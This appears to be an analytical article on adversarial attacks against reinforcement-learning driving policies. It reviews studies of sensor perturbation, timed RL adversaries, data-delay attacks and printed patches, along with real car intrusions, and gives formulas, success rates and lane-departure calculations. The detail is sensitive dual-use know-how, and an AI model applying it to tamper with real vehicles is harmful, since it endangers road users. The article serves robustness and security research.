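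Collecting enough driving data wouldn't be difficult. At 36 images per second, one camera on a Tesla records 5,000 images in under two and a half minutes. But both studies let the attacker see exactly what the policy received, which on Cart-Pole is four numbers. Someone following a car can film the road only from a different position and doesn't know the car's planned route or what is in its memory. They also see only the car's movement and not the policy's output. If the car slows down, the cause could be a mark on the road, a pedestrian or a turn at the next junction.

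Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the visible states and ignore the hidden ones, but they didn't test this. They also say that copying a combination of several models is still an open problem. A Waymo car uses such a combination, with a separate layer that checks each trajectory.

A copy may also lack the errors that an attacker hopes to find in the original. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues planted unusual responses to a few abnormal states in their target policies, as a hidden proof of ownership. The copies performed as well as the originals in normal conditions but didn't reproduce the planted responses. An attack also works by giving the policy abnormal inputs, so the copy may respond to it differently than the original would.

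### Published software and purchased cars

openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, comes closest to giving strangers white-box access to a policy on public roads. Owners run it on an add-on device in ordinary cars, and comma.ai publishes both the code and the trained weights. An attacker can study the exact network and the controller that follows it, provided that the victim runs a version the attacker can identify. But comma.ai has trained its driving models mainly by imitation, so a successful attack on openpilot would reveal little about weaknesses specific to RL.

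Research models such as TCP are public too. A result against one of them applies to real cars only if some car runs that model or a close variant. A manufacturer could, for example, adapt a public model and keep the new weights secret. The robot-arm experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that such secrecy would give limited protection, though the large difference between their two groups of targets makes it hard to say how much adaptation would be enough to stop an attack.

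An attacker who buys the car is the hardest case to judge. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can obtain a car's network weights from its make and model, but their experiments used public research models, in CARLA and on a small indoor robot car. An attacker who knows the make and model knows which software to look for, but someone would still have to extract the weights from the car's computer. A buyer can attempt this in private, and the extracted weights would match those in every car with the same software version until an update replaces the network.

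Even without the weights, the owner can place objects in front of the car and measure how it steers. By trial and error alone, testing a change to each cell of a 10,000-cell printed pattern would take 167 hours for a single round at one minute per test, and the effect of one cell would probably be too small to measure. A surrogate makes the search much more practical, because the owner can compute a few dozen promising patterns on it and try only those on the car.

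Outsiders can't buy a Waymo taxi. They can ride in one or follow it, but they would have to test their adversarial patterns in public and in view of the car's cameras.

| Target | Policy weights | What the car observes during the attack | Tests beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy in the researcher's own simulator | Known | Known exactly | Unlimited |
| Car running openpilot | Published | Estimated from outside | Unlimited, on a computer or in the attacker's own car |
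| Car on sale with secret software | Secret unless someone extracts them | Estimated from outside | Many, in the attacker's own car |
| Waymo taxi | Secret, except to insiders or thieves | Estimated from outside | Few, in public |

An attacker could realistically get white-box knowledge of openpilot's policy, and conceivably of the policy in a car on sale, but an outsider attacking a Waymo taxi would probably have to work black-box. In all three cases, the attacker can't realistically know exactly what the car is observing at a given moment without access to its internal data. This seriously hinders an attack that must compute a new change for every camera image, but it matters much less for a pattern prepared in advance to work across many positions and lighting conditions.

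## Altering sensor data inside the car

The most studied attack on RL policies assumes that the attacker can change sensor data before it reaches the policy. The camera takes a correct picture of the road, the attacker changes some of the pixel values, and the policy acts on the altered image. This takes a few lines of code in a simulator, but in a car the attacker needs a program or device somewhere on the path from sensor to policy. An attacker with that much access may have easier ways to cause a crash.

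### How small changes add up

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in the form shown earlier, pushes the policy away from its normal action. An attacker who wants a particular wrong action a′, such as hard acceleration, can instead define the error L as the distance from that action and reduce it:

o′ = o − ε · sign(∇ₒL), where L = (π(o) − a′)²

Here π(o) is the action that the policy chooses for observation o. Suppose the action is a steering value between −1 and 1, computed as a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001. With ε = 0.01, changing one input by ε shifts the steering by an average of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and changing all 10,000 in the harmful direction shifts it by 0.1. This is the largest harmful shift possible for this policy, because every input has already changed by as much as the limit allows.

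Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If the weights are all equally large and each input moves up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is about 0.001, a hundredth of the total an attacker can produce.

Whether a steering change of 0.1 is dangerous depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a steering value of 1 turns the front wheels by 30 degrees, so 0.1 turns them by 3 degrees. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 metres per second, would be about a metre off its line after one second if nothing corrected it. If the change lasted for a single frame of a 36-frames-per-second camera, the car's heading would change by only about 0.3 degrees. An attacker who can't keep up the change for many frames has to find a moment when a brief error is enough to be dangerous.

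Real networks aren't linear, so the harmful direction changes as the inputs change. Iterative methods, such as the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore take many small steps and compute a new gradient at each one. They often find more effective perturbations than FGSM but take longer to compute.

### Choosing the moment

A wrong command is dangerous during the few seconds when a car turns left across oncoming traffic, but at most other times it only makes the ride less comfortable. Early timed attacks on RL agents used a fixed rule to pick the moment. Lin and colleagues, for example, interfered whenever the policy's preference for one action exceeded a threshold that had to be set in advance.

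*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) replaced the rule with an RL adversary that learns when to interfere. Newer attacks have kept much of this design. The victim drives in SUMO and has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. It observes 26 numbers: its own speed and direction, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. It can only accelerate or brake.

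At each step the adversary receives the same 26 numbers, the action the victim is about to take, and the number of interventions left. It outputs a switch, which determines whether to interfere, and a lure, which is the target acceleration for the victim. If the switch is on, FGSM or PGD computes a change to the 26 numbers that should bring the victim's action close to the lure. The adversary earns one point for a collision and nothing otherwise. Fan and colleagues decided against rewarding it for the victim's losses, because it might then have learned only to slow the car down.

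The table gives collision rates over 100 test runs, with FGSM as the gradient method. SAC and TD3 are RL algorithms, and FNI-RL is an RL method designed for safer driving. In the last column, the attacker replaces the victim's action rather than altering the observation.

| Victim | No attack | Timed attack (average interventions) | Attack at every step | Direct change of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
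| PPO | 10% | 96% (2.5) | 98% | 100% |
| SAC | 0% | 88% (2.7) | 94% | 100% |
| TD3 | 20% | 94% (2.0) | 100% | 94% |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 94% (2.8) | 100% | 94% |

Two or three well-timed changes did nearly as much damage as constant interference. The paper's main claim is an improvement of more than 130% in "attack efficiency", defined as the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05n), where n is the average number of interventions. By this measure, an attack can score twice as high as another while causing slightly fewer crashes.

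The victims were also weak drivers. They had trained for only 12,000 steps, and the TD3 driver crashed in a fifth of its turns with no attacker present. In lighter traffic, the PPO driver crashed in 32% of runs without an attack. The attack caused fewer collisions in lighter traffic because there were fewer cars to hit. Collision rates across the four victims were 64% to 84%, compared with 88% to 98% in heavy traffic.

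Fan and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the adversary has no access to the policy's parameters or gradients. But FGSM and PGD need gradients, so the attacker must have either the policy or a surrogate that resembles it. *Less is More* also gives no value for ε, so readers cannot judge how large the changes were.

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in the follow-up *Sharpening the Spear*, set ε to 0.05 and allowed four interventions in an episode of up to 30 steps. With so few chances to act, an RL adversary gets little practice and its training becomes unstable, so they first trained an imitation model on 250,000 examples from successful attacks by earlier adversaries. A new adversary then started close to this model and relied on it less as its own results improved. BIM computed each perturbation in 50 gradient steps.

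Without an attack, the PPO, SAC and TD3 drivers collided in at most 2% of runs. The guided adversary raised the collision rate to between 64% and 81% in the left turn and between 56% and 82.5% when the car merged onto a main road. It beat an adversary trained without guidance by about 8 percentage points on average, but most of that difference came from the TD3 driver in the left turn, where guidance raised the rate from 39% to 81%. The average gain over the other five cases was less than 2 points. For the TD3 driver in the merge, the guided adversary did worse, causing collisions in 56% of runs compared with 65.5% for the unguided one.

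The imitation model was much weaker when it attacked alone, causing collisions in 16% of merges. Doubling the permitted change, ε, to 0.1 reduced this to 8%. A larger permitted change seems to help little if the adversary attacks at the wrong moment or lures the agent toward the wrong action.

The physical size of a change of ε = 0.05 depends on how the inputs are scaled. If distances of 0 to 200 metres are scaled to 0 to 1 in the policy's input, a change of 0.05 shifts another vehicle's apparent position by 10 metres, or two car lengths. A tracking module that had followed the vehicle for several seconds could detect such a jump.

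### Delaying data instead of changing it

A perturbation has to suit the type of sensor, because noise that works on an image can't be added to a speed reading in the same way. The delay attack by Xiong and Chang avoids this problem by replacing current data with older data from the same source. Driving software pairs an image with other readings if their timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance, but this test doesn't check whether the data were recorded at the same moment. An attacker can therefore hold back an image, give it a new timestamp, and get it accepted as current.

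In the experiments, the adversary could replace either the front camera image or the numerical data (speed and planned route points) with the version from ten steps earlier. It could do this at up to 30 steps per episode, and episodes lasted at most 50 steps. Xiong and Chang compared this adversary with delays at random times and with an adversary that learned when to add PGD noise. DARRL is an RL method designed to withstand altered observations, but Xiong and Chang trained their version on unaltered ones. The last driver in the table uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. All figures are collision rates in dense CARLA traffic.

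| Victim | No attack | Random delay, one source | Random delay, both sources | Learned noise attack | Learned delay attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Vision-language driver | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 62% |

Random delays to one source largely failed, and the PPO driver crashed slightly less often with them than without. The delay attack's harm came from its timing and choice of source. The noise attack was more effective than the delay attack against DARRL but had no effect on the vision-language driver, so a driver that resists one kind of altered data may still be vulnerable to another.

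These rates are lower than those in the SUMO experiments, but the two sets aren't comparable. The PPO driver in CARLA had trained for 440,000 steps, used images as input and crashed less often when not attacked than its SUMO counterpart in *Less is More*. The delay attack also needed far more interventions, about 24 per episode against PPO, or roughly half of a full-length episode.

Xiong and Chang's attacker must run the policy on the true sensor data to see what action it would produce, then decide whether to deliver different data. This requires either a working copy of the policy or a way to make the car's own policy run twice within one step.

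### An attack that failed and an attack on a learner

He, Zhao and Mori, in *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, a poster from a 2024 security conference, report a sensor attack with a success rate close to zero. They tested an agent that drove in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and had learned with Q-learning, an older and simpler form of RL. They assume the attacker is an insider who maintains the model and hides malicious code in it. When the car was already turning towards the side of the lane it was on, the code shifted the car's position and angle readings by 0.1 or 0.3. A second attack, which left the readings alone and moved the steering command to the neighbouring setting, worked much better. It succeeded in about 60% of 50 runs with one trigger and 78% with a more sensitive one.

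He and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the victim's steering, which has only five settings, so a small change in a reading rarely leads to a different one. This can't be the whole explanation, because tiny perturbations easily defeat game-playing agents that also choose from a short list of actions. It probably also mattered that the shift was a fixed amount, not optimised for this policy, and that it affected two kinds of reading instead of thousands of pixels, which gave an attacker few small changes to combine. The result is therefore weak evidence that RL drivers resist sensor attacks in general.

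Hosseini, Houti and Qadir (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform*, altered the camera images of a driving agent during training. Duckietown is an open-source platform with small robot cars, but the experiments took place in its simulator. The altered images impaired the agent's learning with PPO, and Duckietown shows the resulting agent moving in circles. In a second attack, false rewards taught the agent to drive in the wrong direction. The researchers left tests on the physical robot for future work. These attacks require access to the training process, but not necessarily to the car.

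### What the attacker reads and writes

All these attackers need more than the ability to add a little noise. The table lists what each one uses while the car is driving. The perturbation in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) is prepared in advance and requires the least at the moment of attack.

| Attack | Reads at every step | Writes |
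|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | All 26 numbers, the victim's intended action | A computed change to the numbers, at two or three steps on average |
| *Sharpening the Spear* | The same | A change of up to 0.05 per number, at no more than four steps |
| Xiong and Chang | Camera image, speed, route points, the victim's intended action | An old version of one source, at no more than 30 steps |
| He and colleagues, sensor attack | Lane position and angle | A fixed shift to both, whenever the trigger condition holds |
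| He and colleagues, action attack | Lane position and angle, the chosen steering | The neighbouring steering setting |
| Tekgul and Marchal, prepared perturbation | Nothing | The same small change to every observation |

The two attacks in SUMO also need gradients from the policy or a surrogate. Tekgul and Marchal's attack needs the policy's weights beforehand. Intervening at fewer steps makes an attack harder to notice but requires the same access, since the adversary must watch every step to choose when to intervene.

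### Reaching the data in a real car

Where an attacker must alter data depends on the policy's inputs. The 26 numbers in the SUMO experiments describe surrounding traffic. In a modular car, perception software writes such a list to the driving computer's memory, so the attacker has to control software on that computer. Camera images usually reach the computer over fast dedicated links, which an attacker could tap with a device on the cable, one car at a time. Wheel speeds and commands to the brakes and steering commonly travel over the CAN bus, a much slower network shared by many parts of the car.

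Tesla's seven cameras produce about 1.26 billion pixels per second. At one byte per pixel, that is about 10 gigabits per second, or 10,000 times the capacity of a classic CAN bus, so an intruder who has reached only that bus can't alter camera images there. The intruder might be able to falsify or delay speed readings, which would be part of Xiong and Chang's attack. They suggest that numerical data is often the more sensitive target because it affects the controls directly. But their experiments changed speed and route points together, and a car computes its planned route inside the driving computer.

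In the best-known published intrusion, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through its entertainment system's mobile connection. They then sent their own messages on the CAN bus, the car's control network. They could stop the accelerator from working on a highway and disable the brakes at low speed. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A human was driving the Jeep, so the attack did not involve a driving policy.

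A later intrusion came much closer to the access that the RL attacks assume. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab described how its researchers had taken control of the computer that ran Tesla's Autopilot. Software with that much control could presumably alter camera images before the network processed them. The researchers also used their access to steer the car with a game controller, without needing to mislead the driving software.

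Both cases are several years old, and we can't infer from them how hard it would be to hack a car built in 2026. But they make it reasonable to assume that a skilled team can sometimes get into a car's computers.

### Computing the change in time

A simulator can pause traffic while the attacker computes a perturbation, but on a real road the scene will have changed if the computation takes too long.

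Tekgul and Marchal measured this limit on Atari games, which show 60 images per second. That left about 16 milliseconds per image for the attack after the agent's response time. Against an agent playing Pong, FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds. An earlier method, which averages gradients over the first part of each game and then reuses the result, took 5.3 seconds, so the attacker would have had to pause the game.

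These figures don't carry over to a large driving network. The Atari agents took in four small grey images, or 28,224 numbers. Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, which together need roughly three times as much computation as a decision. Suppose a car's policy needs 20 milliseconds to decide and a new image arrives every 28. On the same hardware, one gradient takes about 60 milliseconds, during which at least two new images arrive. An attack with 50 gradient steps takes 3 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres. A faster computer elsewhere would help only if the attacker could send it the images quickly enough. A smaller surrogate would also save time, but the attack may transfer badly to the car's policy.

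Policies with a memory create another difficulty for the attacker. The Atari agents base each decision on the last four images, and FGSM computes its change after seeing all four. By then, three of them are already in the agent's memory, so the attacker has to rewrite that memory. Tekgul and Marchal think it is too much to assume that an attacker can do this, and point out that anyone who can rewrite the memory could simply destroy its contents instead of computing a careful perturbation. A car that keeps 30 seconds of video would pose the same problem on a much larger scale.

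The proposed solution is a universal perturbation, a single precomputed change that misleads the policy in almost any state. The attacker records one episode, copies the victim's network, and keeps the observations in which the choice of action matters most. A program goes through these observations one at a time, and whenever the current perturbation fails to change the action, it adds the smallest extra change that does and trims the total to the limit ε. The target is to change the action in 95% of the observations. In the Pong tests, this preparation took between 11 and 138 seconds on average, depending on the agent and the variant. Adding the finished perturbation to an observation took 0.027 milliseconds.

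With ε = 0.01, these perturbations destroyed the performance of agents trained with three RL algorithms on three games, except for the PPO agent playing Freeway. Random noise of the same size had little effect, as the linear example would suggest. One variant adds the same change to every incoming image, so the agent's memory fills with altered images without separate tampering.

Driving agents are likely to be harder to attack. Steering and acceleration are continuous, and in Tekgul and Marchal's tests on simulated walking robots, whose actions are also continuous, the attacks needed an ε of about 0.2 to work well. They attribute this partly to their method, which lowered the critic's estimate of the situation rather than targeting the action. Road scenes also vary far more than scenes in an Atari game. Tekgul and Marchal tried a simpler universal attack, based on averaged gradients, on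 a classifier of varied photographs, and it succeeded on at most 30% of them. The more elaborate method they had adapted for their own attack had reached 78% in earlier work.

An attacker could also prepare several perturbations, each meant to cause a different wrong action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes one such method, CopyCAT, and notes that prepared perturbations are generally less effective than ones computed for each observation but require no computation during the attack. For a car, one perturbation might cause braking and another a left turn, and a learned adversary could choose between them. This would combine good timing with very little computation. *Less is More* mentions a similar combination from earlier work, but Fan and colleagues considered it difficult to extend to driving, which has continuous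 actions and complicated states.

### Why not simply use the brakes?

An intruder who can rewrite sensor data inside a car may also be able to send commands to the brakes, steering or motor. Sending commands directly would require no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of the policy. It would also work on cars without an RL policy, such as the Jeep that Miller and Valasek hacked.

The experiments support this objection. In *Less is More*, changing the action directly caused collisions in 94% to 100% of runs, and for every victim it caused at least as many as the timed sensor attack. Fan and colleagues included the direct change as an ideal case for their own attack to approach. The gap was much larger in the experiments by He and colleagues, where the sensor attack failed and the action attack mostly succeeded. For an attacker who has both kinds of access and wants only a crash, the sensor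 attack fails the last of the six conditions, because a simpler method gives the same result.

An attacker who can alter sensor data may not be able to alter the car's commands, however. Fan and colleagues argue that changing actions requires higher privileges, although they didn't test this on a car. A manufacturer can put the sensors and the controls on separate networks, with a gateway that blocks unexpected messages between them. The brake controller can also verify that a command came from the driving computer. These protections don't stop a misled policy's wrong commands, because the driving computer did send them. For instance, someone who had tampered with a camera's software at the supplier might be able to alter images but not to command the brakes directly. Separation has limits, though, because the same computer may process the images and steer the car, as in the Tesla intrusion.

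An attacker might also alter sensor data to make a crash pass for a software fault. If forged brake commands caused the crash, investigators may find commands in the records that the driving software never issued. With altered sensor data, the records would show the car's own software making a bad decision, perhaps on images that look normal to a person. Delayed images would be even harder to recognise, because each one is a genuine picture of the road. However, the program that alters the data still has to get into the car and may leave traces there.

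Software may be able to detect even small changes. Tekgul and Marchal built a detector that monitors the agent's sequence of actions instead of the images, because an attack disrupts the usual pattern of those actions. They report that it detected all known perturbation attacks on RL agents, including their own. The tests used games and simulated robots. An attacker who knew about the detector might find a way to evade it, and an attack that needs only three interventions gives such a detector less evidence.

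The best reason to study these attacks is to make policies safer against ordinary sensor errors, which occur even if no one attacks the car. If no change to the sensor data smaller than ε can make a policy crash, then no sensor noise smaller than ε can either, whatever its cause. Engineers can use a learned adversary to find dangerous combinations of driving situation and sensor error that ordinary testing would take years to encounter, and then train the policy on them.

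Such a test is easier to interpret when it finds a crash than when it doesn't. The near-zero success rate in the TORCS experiment may be due more to a crude attack than to a robust driver. A crash proves that a dangerous error exists, but not that it is likely to occur by accident. Xiong and Chang's PPO driver crashed in 35.6% of runs when an adversary chose the delays, but in 4% when delays to one source were random.

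## Placing objects and markings where the car will see them

Anyone can leave an object beside a public road or paint marks on its surface. Neither requires access to the car's computers, and getting that access is the main obstacle to altering sensor data. But an attacker with that access can compute a new change for every camera image, while a painted pattern is fixed and has to mislead the policy from both thirty metres and three metres away, at different angles and in different light.

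An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed for this purpose. The pattern can also cover a solid object or consist of a few painted lines. Physical tests of these attacks have targeted either RL policies on small robots and robot arms or driver-assistance systems in production cars. Those driver-assistance systems aren't known to have been trained with RL, so no test is known to have attacked an RL-driven car on a road.

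### Computing one pattern for the whole approach

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, computed a pattern for a rectangle fixed to the ground beside a simulated race track. Their program repeats the same short drive up to 1,000 times. At each step it works out where the rectangle lies relative to the car, warps the flat pattern to the shape it would have from there, and pastes it into the policy's observation:

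o′ₜ = (1 − Mₜ) ⊙ oₜ + Mₜ ⊙ Pₜ

Here oₜ is the ordinary image at step t and Pₜ is the warped pattern. The mask Mₜ is 1 for pixels that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The policy acts on o′ₜ, the car moves, and the program adds up the attacker's loss over the whole drive:

L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

The loss Lₜ could be the distance between the car and the place where the attacker wants it. The program computes how each cell of the pattern affects the total loss, adjusts the cells to reduce it, and repeats the drive.

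The attacker has to simulate the drive when designing the pattern, because a successful pattern changes what the car sees next. If the pattern pulls the car to the left at 25 metres, the camera sees it from further left at 20 metres. A pattern computed from recordings of a normal drive would be designed for the wrong views. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of production software that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, names this dependence between camera frames as one of the main problems its method had to solve.

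Ordinary simulators don't supply the gradients that this calculation needs. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next image from the current image and action, and computed gradients through that network. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms, used a second renderer that does supply gradients to draw only the attacker's object, then pasted the result into the simulator's image.

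A pattern computed for a single drive may fail if the next car arrives a little further to the right. Attackers can deal with this by sampling many conditions and minimising the average loss, a method called expectation over transformation. Lee and colleagues sampled the distance and two viewing angles. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sampled brightness, contrast and rotation, and also computed their pattern so that any part of it would work alone. In their experiments on robot arms, Lu and colleagues used one loop to find a small, invisible change to each image that weakens the patch, and another to improve the patch despite that change.

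Optimising for the average success rate favours a pattern that works fairly well in all conditions. Suppose one pattern works on 90% of approaches in noon sun and 10% at other times, while a second works on 60% at any time. If half of the cars pass at noon, the first pattern works on only 50% of approaches overall, so the program selects the second. An attacker who knew that the victim would pass at noon would do better with the first.

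Attackers face a similar compromise over distance, because only coarse shapes are visible from far away, while fine detail matters up close. Lee and colleagues found that a pattern worked better if they prepared it for long distances first and short ones later. In simulation, this pattern drew the robot arm to the attacker's object in 80% of trials, compared with 74% when they mixed all distances from the start and 67% when they began with short ones.

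### Two seconds to leave the lane

Take a patch that a car can see from 30 metres away on a straight road. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it can act on the policy for 2 seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has (3.6 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.85 metres of free space on each side. A constant sideways acceleration a moves the car by ½at², so to reach the line in 2 seconds it needs

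a = 2 × 0.85 / 2² ≈ 0.43 m/s²

if nothing corrects it. That is about 4% of the acceleration of gravity, and a passenger might take it for a gentle bend. In the car from the earlier steering example, the front wheels would have to turn by only 0.3 degrees, which corresponds to a steering value of about 0.01.

Doubling the car's speed from 15 to 30 metres per second makes little difference to the steering required, because the car follows the same curve across the lane and its front wheels turn by about the same angle. The faster car has half the time and needs four times the sideways acceleration, 1.7 m/s². It also sees the patch in fewer images, 36 per camera instead of 72, at 36 images per second.

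The distance at which the pattern starts to work matters much more. If it doesn't affect the policy until the car is 15 metres away, the slower car also needs an acceleration of 1.7 m/s². At 7.5 metres it needs 6.8 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

Marks on the road surface are at a disadvantage to upright objects because a camera sees them at a very flat angle. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a mark 1 metre long takes up about 0.09 degrees of the view's height at 30 metres and 0.73 degrees at 10 metres. At 20 pixels per degree, that is about 2 and 15 rows of pixels, respectively. An upright board 1 metre tall would fill about 38 rows at 30 metres. Fine detail on the road therefore has little effect until the car is close, and a painter who wants to use the full 2 seconds has to paint long, coarse shapes.

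Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, report preliminary results in which a patch made to look like dirt caused a lane-keeping system to cross the lane boundary in as little as 1.3 seconds. Crossing 0.85 metres of free space in that time would take an acceleration of about 1.0 m/s². The system they attacked combined a lane-detecting neural network with a controller and did not use an RL policy.

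The calculation leaves out steering corrections, which are the attacker's main problem. After one second of sideways acceleration at 0.43 m/s², the car is only 21 centimetres off centre and the real lane markings are still in view. A policy that responded to them could easily steer the car back to the centre.

### Black lines on a simulated road

The simplest of these attacks is to paint lines on the road. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) drew black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and recorded how two end-to-end driving models responded. Both models came with CARLA and steered from camera images. One was trained by imitation learning and the other by A3C, an RL algorithm.

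Boloor and colleagues searched by trial and error rather than computing gradients. Each trial took 20 to 40 seconds, and checking two independent lines on a grid of positions and angles would have taken 12,960 trials, or about 45 days by their estimate. They instead used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next pattern. Each search ran 400 random trials, then 600 chosen by the model. The attacker doesn't need to know the policy's internals, but does need a copy of it to run in a simulator, because nobody could repaint a public road a thousand times.

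The table gives the outcomes of the 600 chosen trials against the imitation driver, using the most effective of three measures of success, which rewards any departure from the normal steering angles.

| Road | Stayed in lane | Entered opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

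The 95.2% figure measures how productive the search was, not how often one set of painted lines would make passing cars crash. Every trial used a new pattern, and the search kept returning to the kind of pattern that had already worked.

Boloor and colleagues suspect that the imitation driver's network mistook the lines on the road for a kerb. In the right bend, the driver normally gave a steering value of +0.58, with positive values for right. With the lines present it gave −0.18, close to the −0.24 it gave in an ordinary left bend, and images reconstructed from the network's strongest internal signals were similar in these two cases. If the network did mistake the lines for a kerb, the attack depended on a gap in the training data that more varied roads might have closed. On the straight road, the driver could often recover because its training had included random displacements of the car.

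The RL driver was easier to attack than the imitation driver. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, tested single lines and parallel pairs of lines on both drivers, and some patterns made both leave their lanes. But the RL driver also drove worse on unfamiliar roads without any attack, so the researchers concentrated on the imitation driver. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of RL from that of poor driving.

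Both versions require the lines to look unsuspicious and compare them to skid marks, but they also describe the successful patterns as conspicuous, though easy for a human driver to ignore. These descriptions can both be true if people notice the lines and don't care about them, but neither version tests this on human drivers.

### Why a chosen destination is harder

A policy that drifts left or right, early or late, may put the car off the road. But to bring the car to a place the attacker has chosen, the policy has to make specific errors in the right order, and a correct decision in between can disrupt the sequence.

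Boloor and colleagues looked for lines that would make the imitation driver take the wrong exit at a three-way junction without leaving its lane or hitting anything. The success rate was 25.9% for making the car go straight on when it should have turned right, and 23.7% when it should have turned left. It was about 14% for making the car turn right against instructions. For making it turn left, the rate was 1.4% when it should have turned right and zero when it should have gone straight. For every one of these manoeuvres, the researchers also found lines that caused an infraction, such as leaving the lane. These didn't count as successes, but some might satisfy an attacker with a less specific aim.

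Buddareddygari and colleagues did better with an RL driver, though under easier conditions. They attacked an actor-critic policy whose weights they knew, in the simple racing game CarRacing-v0. They specified only the image of the final state, and the program found the actions that led there. Over 25 steps, the pattern brought the car roughly to the chosen place on a straight, a left bend and a right bend. It reduced the reward by 18% on the straight and 32% in each bend. Random patterns reduced the reward by 11% in the right bend and had no effect in the other two cases.

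On the straight, the target was a car completely off the road, but the attacked car ended up only partly off and at a different angle. A longer attack of 30 steps ended farther from the target because the rectangle left the policy's view before the attack was over. Moving the rectangle away from the track, so that part of it was out of view, also weakened the effect.

Two things make the result hard to apply to a road. The policy sees the track from directly above, so a pattern looks about the same size whether it is near or far, and is never seen at a shallow angle. The limit on the pattern, ε, was also 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which allowed almost any shade of grey and made the pattern plainly visible, as one would expect of a billboard. With ε at 0.1, the result was much closer to that of a random pattern. The small ε used in attacks on sensor data has no real equivalent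 here.

Robot-arm experiments by Lee and colleagues complicate the general rule. In simulation, an object textured only to push the arm's actions away from normal made the arm miss its goal in 15% of trials, while one textured to draw the arm towards it did so in 82%. The camera was on the arm's wrist, so the arm lost sight of the object and recovered when it turned away, but saw the object more clearly as it approached. Similarly, a pattern on the verge that attracts a car might stay in view until the end, whereas one that pushes the car away may disappear from the image before the car has left its lane. However, an attacker who relies on attraction can only steer the car towards the place where the pattern is.

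### Printed patterns in front of real robots

Pan and colleagues describe their test as the first attack of this kind on an RL policy in a physical robot. They tested it on an Anki Vector, a toy robot that could go forward, turn left or turn right. It had been trained with DQN in a closed playground, with a reward of 3 for moving forward and a penalty of 10 for hitting anything. They printed a pattern meant to cause a bad action, such as driving into a wall, and mounted it in front of the robot.

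They placed the robot at 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. When the attacker had full knowledge of the policy, the attack succeeded at 55% of the angles with the print straight ahead, and at 33% to 48% with the print too far left, right, up or down. When the attacker didn't know the policy's internals, the rates were 50% with the print straight ahead and 29% to 38% in the other positions.

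These figures are hard to interpret because the results include no comparison with an ordinary picture in the same places. The robot had only three actions, so choosing at random would produce the intended wrong action a third of the time. A trained policy doesn't act at random, but from some angles it may have turned towards the wall anyway. The pattern may therefore have had little effect on the rates for badly placed prints. The rates for prints straight ahead are better evidence of its effect.

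An attacker who doesn't know the policy's internals still has to be able to feed it altered images and read its outputs. For the 84 × 84 pixel images in Pan and colleagues' simulated tests, the basic method needs 14,112 of these queries per image. An improved method that concentrates on the most influential pixels got similar results with about 3,500.

In the racing simulator TORCS, Pan and colleagues changed the road itself rather than its appearance. They varied its friction and bump size by up to 10% to try to bring an RL driver to a chosen state. A learned search got the car only 9% closer to that state than random changes did. Pan and colleagues consider such attacks a more realistic risk than changes to observations because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the software, but in their driving test the attacker gained little control.

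More recent work has moved from toy robots to robot arms and from flat prints to solid objects. Lee and colleagues attacked policies trained with PPO to reach for an object. In simulation, they compared a flat patch with a solid object covered in the attack pattern. When the camera faced the pattern almost directly, the patch drew the arm away in 73% of trials and the solid object in 78%. At angles above 70 degrees, the patch succeeded in 11% and the solid object in 34%. A board seen from 70 degrees to the side appears about a third as wide as from the front, so boards that stand parallel to a road should have the same weakness.

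They then printed the patterns on a cube and a cylinder and tested them on a real Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination.

| Setting and object | Drawn to the object, simulation | Drawn to the object, real robot | Missed its goal, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First setting, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| First setting, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Second setting, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
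| Second setting, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

This is good evidence that a pattern computed in a simulator can mislead a real machine controlled by an RL policy. With only 30 trials per row, the differences between rows are uncertain, but each of the four real objects worked in at least half of its trials.

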